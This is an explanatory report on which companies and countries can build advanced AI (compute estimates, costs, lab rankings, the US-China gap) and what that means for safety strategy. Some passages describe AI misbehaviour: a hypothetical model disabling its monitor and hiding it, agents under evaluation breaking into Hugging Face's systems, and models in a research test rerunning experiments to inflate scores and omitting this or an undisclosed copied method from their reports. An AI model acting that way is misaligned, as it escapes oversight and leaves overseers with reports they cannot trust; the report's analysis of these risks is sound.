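# Who is likely to build advanced AI, and what that means for safety strategy

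## What is advanced AI, and why does it matter who builds it?

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work, or that could do harm on a national or global scale. Companies, most of them in the United States and China, develop today's most capable systems. Governments regulate some of this work and could one day build or take over the leading projects. Some people who worry about the dangers try to make the systems safe, while others want to slow development, limit what the systems may do, or bring the work under international rules. Which of these approaches can succeed depends a good deal on who builds advanced AI and whether they would accept AI that is less than fully general.

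### The main terms

A narrow system can do, or has permission to do, only a limited set of tasks. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo outplays the best humans at the board game Go and does nothing else. A general system can take on new tasks in many fields without anyone rebuilding it for each. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, writes software, answers science questions, browses the web and operates a computer.

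Generality differs from ability. Musser's September 2026 article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text), which were general but barely articulate. There is also no sharp line between narrow and general systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose scheme appears in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), replace the two categories with five levels. Sources differ on how to classify AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites it as superhuman in a single domain. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, classes its successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt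 such models to related tasks like predicting how proteins interact. Anyone who proposes to permit narrow systems and forbid general ones has to decide how to classify such cases.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a skilled person. Other definitions require more or less than this. Genewein and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind, require only the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Expert surveys often use the standard of a machine that could do most human jobs as well as a typical worker, which is one of the definitions listed in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

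Whether AGI already exists depends partly on which definition and test one uses. After Astra's release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI was here, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said it had arrived. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man gave a definition or a test. There is real evidence for their view. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that come without instructions, Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup and 99.9 percent in one that preserves its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the term, told Musser that Astra does nothing he could not do himself, only faster. The definition of advanced AI avoids part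 of this dispute because it includes any system that could shut down a country's power grid, whether or not that system could also run a law firm.

Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. No known system qualifies. Genewein and colleagues set an especially high bar. They require a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

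An agent pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, rather than only answering questions. For example, Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, can edit files, run tests and try again when they fail. Developers build an agent by adding "scaffolding" to an ordinary model. Scaffolding is software that gives the model a memory, tools and a way to act on a computer.

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's outputs and training makes the kind they prefer more common. But in one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, this feedback made systems better at convincing human judges that their answers were correct, without making them better at finding correct answers.

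### How a frontier model is made

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Its main physical input is compute, meaning the specialised chips, and the supporting data centres and software, that it needs to develop, train and run those models.

The developer first gathers text, images and other material from across the internet, then removes duplicates and some of the harmful content. The next stage, pretraining, uses this data to train the model, a network of simple processing units. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection between units. The network predicts a piece of the data, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights so that similar predictions will be slightly better. Over billions or trillions of examples, the network learns grammar, facts and a good deal about how the world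 works. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. The resulting base model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use.

Post-training turns the base model into something useful. Developers may show it worked examples from one field, such as a collection of medical images. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the model's work by comparing its answer with the known solution or running its code, and training then strengthens whatever led to success. Models trained this way learn to write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when they have more compute for those steps. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an interim update to the *International AI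 Safety Report*, attributed many of that year's largest gains to post-training, though they added that pretraining still mattered.

The developer then decides who can use the model. It can sell access over the internet and keep the weights to itself. It can publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone with enough hardware can run or modify and nobody can recall. Or it can reserve the model for its own staff. Internal use matters because a company's best system is not always one it sells. The AGI Society reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proof, and that Astra formalised and checked it.

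Bengio and colleagues note that policymakers and independent researchers know little about how developers build, safeguard and test their most advanced models, and least of all about the models used only inside the company. Some of that secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets, but it also means that a law that takes effect only when a product goes on sale may come too late for the most capable systems. Keeping a model's weights private does not fully protect a developer's lead, because a rival can train its own model on the better model's outputs, a technique known as distillation.

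### Two routes to large-scale harm

An advanced system could do great harm in two ways: people could use it to cause harm, or it could escape human control.

The first is misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and that in one competition an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. It is uncertain how much AI increases these dangers, because defenders can use the same tools to find and repair flaws, and a would-be weapon maker still needs materials and equipment.

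Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, a system needs the ability to undermine oversight, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that lets it do so, such as one with access to cloud computing or permission to run code.

The propensity could come from a person who gives the system harmful instructions. The more common worry is misalignment, which training can produce by accident. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fitted its training perfectly but was not the one they intended.

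Experts disagree about how likely a severe loss of control is. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome. Others think AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues concluded from evidence from before December 2025 that the systems of that time could not cause such a loss of control.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present in a real system. By the panel's definition, people have lost control when they can no longer dependably steer, limit or halt an AI system that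 acts on its own. The episode does not meet the stricter definition used by Bengio and colleagues, because people did stop it.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object to the panel's emphasis on misalignment. They see a company that failed to oversee its own tests, and they fear that talk of misalignment turns a matter of corporate liability into a technical mystery. The panel partly agrees, saying that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. Both readings can be true, since poor containment explains how the agents got out but not why they tried. But the readings point to different remedies, and liability works only if somebody can sue the builder.

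### Why the builder's identity matters

Most governments have no frontier developer on their territory. *AI explained*, a summary of the panel's July 2026 report by the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), notes that many developing countries depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit. Even a government with a frontier developer needs to know what sort of organisation the developer is. The type of organisation determines whom outsiders can persuade, regulate, inspect or deter, how many parties have to cooperate, and how much time they have.

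To illustrate the differences, suppose testers find that a nearly finished model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it, then hides that it did so. Fixing this properly would take six months.

If the builder is **one cautious company** and its nearest rival is a year behind, the company has time to make the repair. That year is its lead time, the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level, and the company can spend half of it on the repair and still be first. Safety researchers need to convince only a small group of executives and board members, and a single government can send inspectors. But much depends on this one organisation. Its judgement has to stay good, its managers must not abuse the system, and thieves must not get the weights.

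Now suppose there are **five rival companies**, all within two months of one another. A firm that pauses to fix a safety problem may find itself behind the other four. Economists would call this a high cost of safety, meaning the money, time or capability a developer gives up by building a system safely. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* in September 2026, Bengio said that the leading companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks and yet describe themselves as locked in a race. If each of the five were 90 percent likely to wait, and each decided independently, all five would wait only about 59 percent of the time. Real companies watch one another, so one firm's pause might encourage the others to pause too or tempt them to press ahead. A law could bind all five if they shared a country, but if two of them were abroad, it would take an agreement between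 states. Their conduct would at least be visible, because companies that sell products have customers, courts and journalists looking at them, and employees who can resign and talk.

With **a secret military project**, almost all of that disappears. Outsiders do not learn of the fault and may not know that the project exists. Civilian regulators lack the clearance to inspect it, and staff who object cannot legally go public. A rival state cannot tell whether the project paused for repairs, so it may assume the worst and hurry its own work. To restrain the project, the rival has only diplomacy, espionage and deterrence, which means threatening retaliation severe enough to outweigh the gain. What counts as misuse also changes, because the military may want the system for the same harm that a company tries to stop its customers from doing. Restraint is still possible, though. A head of government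 could halt the project with one order, with no shareholders to object and no competitor in the same market, which is simpler than getting five chief executives to agree.

Real builders may combine these features. A company can sell chatbots to the public while doing classified work, and a government can take over a private project halfway through.

Who builds advanced AI also affects whether a limit to narrow systems would work. If narrow systems could design drugs and find software flaws nearly as well as general ones, the five rivals would give up little by forgoing general systems, and even a military might accept the limit. If narrow systems are much worse, everyone who signs an agreement has a strong reason to cheat, and the agreement needs inspections that a secret project would refuse. A limit on what a system may do also works only if the builder is willing to keep it in place, so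 a method that works well at the cautious company may be worthless elsewhere.

The choice of safety strategy can also affect who builds advanced AI. Strict rules for companies in one country could give the lead to a foreign rival or to a state laboratory that the rules do not cover. Loud warnings about a race could persuade a government to take over the leading project. Anyone who picks a strategy based on who is likely to build advanced AI therefore has to allow for the chance that the strategy will change who builds it.

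## What does it take to build a frontier system, and which companies can do it?

Building a frontier model takes chips, electricity to run them, skilled researchers and data, and a company has to pay for all of them before the model brings in any revenue. Many companies have some of these. The five frontier developers with the most compute are all American: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (called xAI until SpaceX bought it).

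### The inputs

Outsiders can measure compute better than any other input. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, converts other chips by comparing their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. By that measure, one Google TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100s, although the real ratio depends on the task.

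In 2024 Epoch AI found that the compute used to train frontier models was growing four to five times a year. Chips become only about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so fourfold growth in compute roughly triples the cost of training each year. A company that spends $100 million on a frontier training run today would spend nearly $3 billion on a frontier run three years from now.

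That covers only the final run. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments instead, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and other developers show the same pattern. Developers use experiments to learn which designs and data deserve a full-scale run, so a company that could afford only the final run would have to guess at both.

The data centres that OpenAI used had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Single sites are also growing, and the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Chips that a company has bought may sit in storage while a site waits for power or for engineers to install them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) models a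 delay of six weeks to six months between sale and use.

Skilled researchers are scarce and expensive. In 2025 Meta spent $15 billion on a deal to bring in the chief executive of Scale AI, a data start-up, and Mark Zuckerberg delivered soup to researchers he hoped to hire. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development that year, of which only about $8 billion went on compute. Staff and data presumably account for much of the rest. Even so, talent is a poor substitute for chips. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites leading researchers who thought that a company with all the world's most brilliant people but a hundredth of the compute would probably make less progress than companies make today.

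Anyone can collect text from the public internet, but the worked examples and checkable tasks that developers use in post-training are harder to get. Pistillo and colleagues report that developers now use AI agents to generate and filter pretraining data, and to supply the reward signal in later training. This helps developers that already have a good model. But some data may have to come from slow real-world experiments, which *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists among the possible constraints on progress.

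Building a frontier system also takes a lot of money. In 2025 Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion on cloud compute and took in about $4.5 billion in revenue, so it could not have paid for its compute without investors. By July 2026 its annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) had reached $65 billion, and OpenAI's had passed $40 billion by August. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) summarises the Financial Times story that gives both annualised figures, which come from anonymous sources. OpenAI still needs outside capital, since it has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

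Rising costs reduce the number of companies that can compete, because a developer pays for its next model with what the current one earns, or with what investors expect it to earn. A company whose model is slightly worse than its rivals' sells less and raises less, just when the next model costs three times as much. The leaders' revenue has so far grown faster than their costs. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in the part of 2026 he could measure. Companies without such growth need a rich parent company. The cost is heavy even for rich parents, as capital spending now takes most of the operating profits of the leading data-centre builders.

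### Who had the compute at the end of 2025

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of how much compute each of the five developers was using at the end of 2025. The estimates include compute for research, training and running finished models for users (inference).

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | OpenAI's disclosure of its power capacity |
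| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chip fleet and a rough estimate of DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A leaked OpenAI memo about Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chip fleet and a rough estimate of the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Company statements and satellite images of two sites |

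The medians add up to about 6.1 million, well under half of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were running worldwide. The rest served other developers and cloud customers, and handled tasks such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

OpenAI's figure is one of the firmer ones. Epoch AI started from the disclosed 1.9 gigawatts and assumed that the chips OpenAI added each year matched Nvidia's sales mix, with a short delay for installation. It divided the power among the chip types, calculated how many of each it could run, and converted them all to H100-equivalents. As a check, it divided OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion by rental prices, which gave 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the bill gives 506,000 and the power figure gives 384,000.

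The estimate for Anthropic starts from a less reliable figure. OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, and a company has an obvious motive to make a rival look small. Epoch AI allowed for error in that number and assumed that about half of the power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computing per watt than Nvidia's newest. The result is about 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt, or 1.19 million in all. This fits well with the size of a single campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, which held around 470,000 H100-equivalents. It fits badly with Anthropic's cloud bill, which was only 42 percent of OpenAI's even though its supposed power capacity was about three quarters as large. Cheaper chips, or a surge of new capacity late in the year, could explain the gap.

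The ranges for DeepMind and Meta's lab are the widest because outsiders can't easily see how a large company uses its chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned almost 5 million H100-equivalents, that about 69 percent of these were running, and that DeepMind used about 46 percent of the running chips. DeepMind's share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two thirds, so it may have had more compute than OpenAI. Meta also uses AI chips to recommend posts and advertisements, and Epoch AI says its estimate of the split is rough. SpaceXAI's range is narrow because nearly all of its chips were at two known sites near Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. The documentation gives a slightly different median for SpaceXAI, 635,000.

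### Owning chips and renting them

A list of the companies that own the most chips would look quite different. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are hyperscalers, companies that own very large fleets of data centres. Together they held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the compute they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026.

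Renting lets a young company grow much faster than building would, but it also makes the company dependent on its competitors. Google sells chip time to Anthropic and develops Gemini to compete with it. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month from SpaceX, which has a competing lab of its own. Companies that rent out compute also have other customers and need some for their own projects. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, and selling more of it leaves less for DeepMind.

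The distinction matters for anyone who wants to count potential builders or influence them. A regulator who looked only at companies that own computing hardware would miss OpenAI and Anthropic, but the handful of companies that lease hardware to developers also matter because they could refuse to renew the leases.

### What a newcomer would need

To match the 615,000 H100-equivalents that put SpaceXAI in fifth place, a new company would need about 243,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, each of which counts as about 2.53 H100s. Each chip draws about 2,090 watts, including its share of the server and related equipment, for a total of 508 megawatts, or roughly what 400,000 American homes use. Cooling and other overheads would multiply that by 1.1 to 1.7, so the company would need one or more sites with a total of 560 to 860 megawatts.

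How much the newcomer would pay depends heavily on when it signs a rental contract. In August 2025, long contracts cost $1.30 to $1.60 per H100-equivalent per hour, which would put the fleet at between $7 billion and $8.6 billion a year. Compute has since become scarce. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month, starting in October 2026, for 110,000 chips that Epoch AI treats as equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. That is about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour. At that rate the fleet would cost about $24 billion a year, and a start-up is unlikely to get better terms than Google.

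Buying might be cheaper over several years, but it takes more money at the start. Capital spending on Colossus was about $6 billion in 2024. If that sum paid for all 200,000 chips in the first two phases of Colossus 1, the price was $30,000 per H100-equivalent, and 615,000 of them would cost about $18 billion. The newcomer would still have to hire researchers and buy data. OpenAI probably spent several billion dollars on both in 2025.

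By the time the chips were running, fifth place would have required more compute. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, with around 1.1 million left for its own lab after the deal with Anthropic. The Google contract takes another 280,000, but Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 alone to reach 1.8 million by early 2027. For comparison, the start-up Reflection AI is paying SpaceX $150 million a month, which at Google's rate would buy about 46,000 H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of what fifth place required a year ago.

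A new company can reach this scale, as xAI did. It began in 2023 and had 100,000 Nvidia chips running at its Colossus 1 data center by September 2024. But few founders can raise money as easily as Elon Musk, and xAI has since become part of a larger company.

### Who leads now

Anthropic had the top-ranked released model in November 2026. *The Epoch Brief* reported on 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). In its October ranking, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had tied for first with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Anthropic's sole lead therefore appeared within three weeks, and it could disappear as quickly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in the October ranking, the closest Google had been to the front since February.

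Meta and SpaceXAI are harder to place, but neither looks like a leader. In May 2026 Epoch AI described Meta as spending heavily to catch up. SpaceX has let two rivals use many of its chips, which suggests that the chips earn more when other companies use them than when its own lab does.

Companies' ranking by compute does not match their ranking by model quality. Anthropic was third in compute at the end of 2025 and had the best released model less than a year later. This may be partly because the compute figures are old. Anthropic reportedly planned to spend around $6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, nearly as much as in all of 2025.

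These rankings also leave out models that developers keep for their own staff, such as the one OpenAI credited with its Navier–Stokes proof. Pistillo and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research report that the companies now treat their internal agents as the real frontier. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday.

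Companies keep it mostly secret how much better their unreleased models are. The best outside evidence so far comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and accepts no payment from the companies, although they give it access and free use of their models. From August to October 2026, it examined Anthropic's internal performance data, including data on unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. The public therefore still knows almost nothing about how far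 Anthropic's internal models are ahead of its products.

### Does AI that speeds up research extend the lead?

A company with the best model can use it to build the next one. The British government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (30 November 2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which more capable AI does more research, which produces more capable AI. If the loop is strong and each company keeps its best model to itself, a small lead could grow until nobody can close it. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the companies expect that an early advantage could compound in this way.

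Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude, the company's model, led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" is a high level on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level below, agents do large chunks of the work under close human direction, and more than 90 percent of Anthropic's work had reached at least that level. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. Because Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, the estimates are better evidence that Claude's share rose than of exactly how much it rose.

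AI's share of the work is also different from the gain in speed. If researchers spend half their time on code and an AI makes coding eight times faster, the other half still takes as long as before, so the whole job goes less than twice as fast. Kwa, giving his own view and not METR's, argues for a similar reason that Anthropic's eightfold rise in code need not mean an eightfold rise in research speed. Less reassuringly, each time a company automates one of the remaining slow steps, its earlier automation does more to speed up the whole job. Anthropic has reported that Claude spends about 80 percent of its working sessions waiting for a human to respond.

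METR's estimate of a doubling is the closest thing to a direct measurement of speed, but it is imprecise. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and it found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI does best.

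The models have looked much weaker on less clearly defined work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on this method. Each got 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and interpret the results.

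On a generous reading, Sol's technique produced 35 percent of the human method's improvement, but it also slowed training. Correcting for this reduced the figure to 15 percent, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both acknowledged in their records that this would inflate the result. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

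Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were apparently trained on the paper and still failed to match it. Astra came closest, by partly rebuilding the published method without disclosing it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method but stopped after several failed experiments. These models, at least, had trouble carrying out a known idea, so a shortage of ideas doesn't fully explain their failure.

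The test covered one technique on a modest budget, and Anthropic has since released a stronger model, so it is better evidence about the summer of 2026 than about the winter. Claude's research judgement also seems to be improving. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an internal experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research projects. Its choices were as good as the human researcher's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. The two bodies of evidence are compatible, because an AI that programs quickly but reasons badly about what to try can double the output of a laboratory full of good researchers and still achieve little when left alone.

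AI widens the leader's lead only if it speeds up the leader more than everyone else. Suppose a follower is six months behind, and AI doubles the leader's pace but not the follower's. After a year, the leader has made two years' worth of progress at the old rate and the follower has made one, so the gap is 18 months. If the follower's own AI tools make it one and a half times as fast, it makes 18 months' worth of progress and the gap is 12 months. Developers sell models that are good at programming, and their rivals can use them or build their own. A leader would have to keep its best research tools private for a long time to get the larger gap.

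### What helps followers

The cost of reaching any given level of ability falls every year as chips improve and researchers learn which methods work. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model scores about as well on cybersecurity as the best private models did six or seven months earlier. A follower that only wants last year's abilities can reach them with a smaller research budget than the leaders needed. This also reduces the leaders' income, since many customers do not need the best model. According to the Financial Times story that Willison summarises, users were passing over Anthropic's top model for cheaper ones.

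Distillation speeds this up because it gives a rival some of a better model's abilities without the experiments that produced them, but the rival can distill only models it can query. A developer can protect its strongest model from being copied this way by keeping it for internal use, but then it gives up sales. It cannot do that with every model, because it needs revenue to pay for chips.

Departing staff can take knowledge of experimental results with them. Developers spend so much compute on finding out what works that a researcher who knows a promising idea failed may save a new employer from using thousands of chips to test it again. Meta's hiring in 2025 was aimed at this knowledge as well as at talent. After a year of extraordinary pay offers, and with around a million H100-equivalents, Meta had still not clearly caught up with the top three developers, which suggests that a few dozen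 people cannot bring everything a leading developer knows.

The leaders may also run short of room to grow. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI considers a case in which the two start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples. Their share would reach 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. From then on, their compute could grow only as fast as the chip industry. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of the world's output, and would have to more than double every year to keep up fourfold growth. If the leaders grew more slowly, other companies could catch up in quality more easily, but by then the two leaders would be using most of the chips.

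So the top three companies look able to overtake one another, but newcomers look much less likely to catch up. A start-up can reach last year's frontier, but staying at this year's takes tens of billions of dollars and a supplier willing to rent it chips. The companies most likely to join the top three are those that already own chips. Microsoft and Amazon both have teams working on large models, though the teams appear less advanced than the labs at Google and Meta. If Microsoft or Amazon decided to compete in earnest, it could take back the capacity it now rents to OpenAI or Anthropic as the contracts expire, which would weaken one of the leaders.

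## How close are developers in China and other countries?

Chinese developers are close behind the American leaders. In 2026 their best public models were roughly four to eight months behind on demanding work, although they scored almost as well on many common tests. Chinese developers built these models with a small share of the world's AI chips. No other country has its own developer as close to the American leaders.

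### The main Chinese developers

DeepSeek, a start-up, shook stock markets around the world in January 2025 with R1, a model that cost less than similar American ones. It previewed V4 in April 2026 and released V4.1 Flash in September. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 in July. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June, GLM-5.3 in August and GLM-5.4 in November. Alibaba, best known for online shopping, previewed Qwen3.8-Max in July and called it its most powerful Qwen model, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). All four companies have published the weights of leading models.

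ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes the Doubao models. In China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, counts them among the world's top tier. Huawei trains models too, but it matters more as China's main supplier of AI chips.

### Three ways to measure the gap

Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, compares the best US and Chinese benchmark scores. China's were 9 percent lower in May 2026 and 6 percent lower in June, after averaging 10 to 15 percent lower over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 percent. 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), a Chinese summary of that analysis, gives the scores behind the figure. On LiveBench, a collection of questions, puzzles and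 tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4.

Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 percent in March, well below Bloomberg's figure for May. The size of a percentage gap depends heavily on the test, and the American lead probably did not triple in two months.

Models with similar scores can also differ greatly in ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models using a method from school examinations. It estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty, as examiners do for students and questions. A model's chance of completing a task depends on the difference between the two, and is 50% when they are equal.

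On CAISI's scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. Every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as good. If V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance of solving a hard task, GPT-5.5 has about a 93 percent chance. If V4 Pro has a 97 percent chance on an easy task, GPT-5.5's chance is above 99 percent. The same difference in ability produces a gap of 43 percentage points on the hard task and less than 3 on the easy one. The actual results showed the same pattern, with GPT-5.5 scoring 100 percent and V4 Pro 97 percent on one mathematics contest, but 71 and 32 percent on a set of difficult cybersecurity challenges.

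Lead time avoids this problem because it compares release dates. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro matched models that were only two months old. CAISI's estimate is more believable. Although CAISI works for a government that is competing with China, it chose its tests before it saw the results, and some of the tests were private, so no developer could have trained for those.

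Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed the frontier of its index by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Every model at that frontier was American. In May 2026, Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. That gap is a rough guide to China's position, since many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

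Estimates in months also depend on how one counts. Companies release models at intervals, and a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 lists three ways to handle this: count from the next better American model, count from the next worse one, or fit a trend line through each country's results. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that V4 Pro scored between GPT-5, from August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, from that November, on narrow cybersecurity tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. V4 Pro came out in April 2026, so it was five months behind if one counts from Claude Opus 4.5 and eight if one counts from GPT-5.

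Rank is the least stable measure. In July the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By mid-September it was ninth, according to ABC News. It fell because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had all released new models. Rank also doesn't show how far a model is behind the leader. V4.1 Flash ranked sixth on LiveBench even though its score was within 3 percent of the top score.

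### Did China catch up in July?

Because of Kimi K3, some analysts came to believe that the American lead had almost gone. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made a serious case in a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Kimi K3 had outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and trailed only the newest American models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) notes that it also beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, the part of programming that produces what users see.

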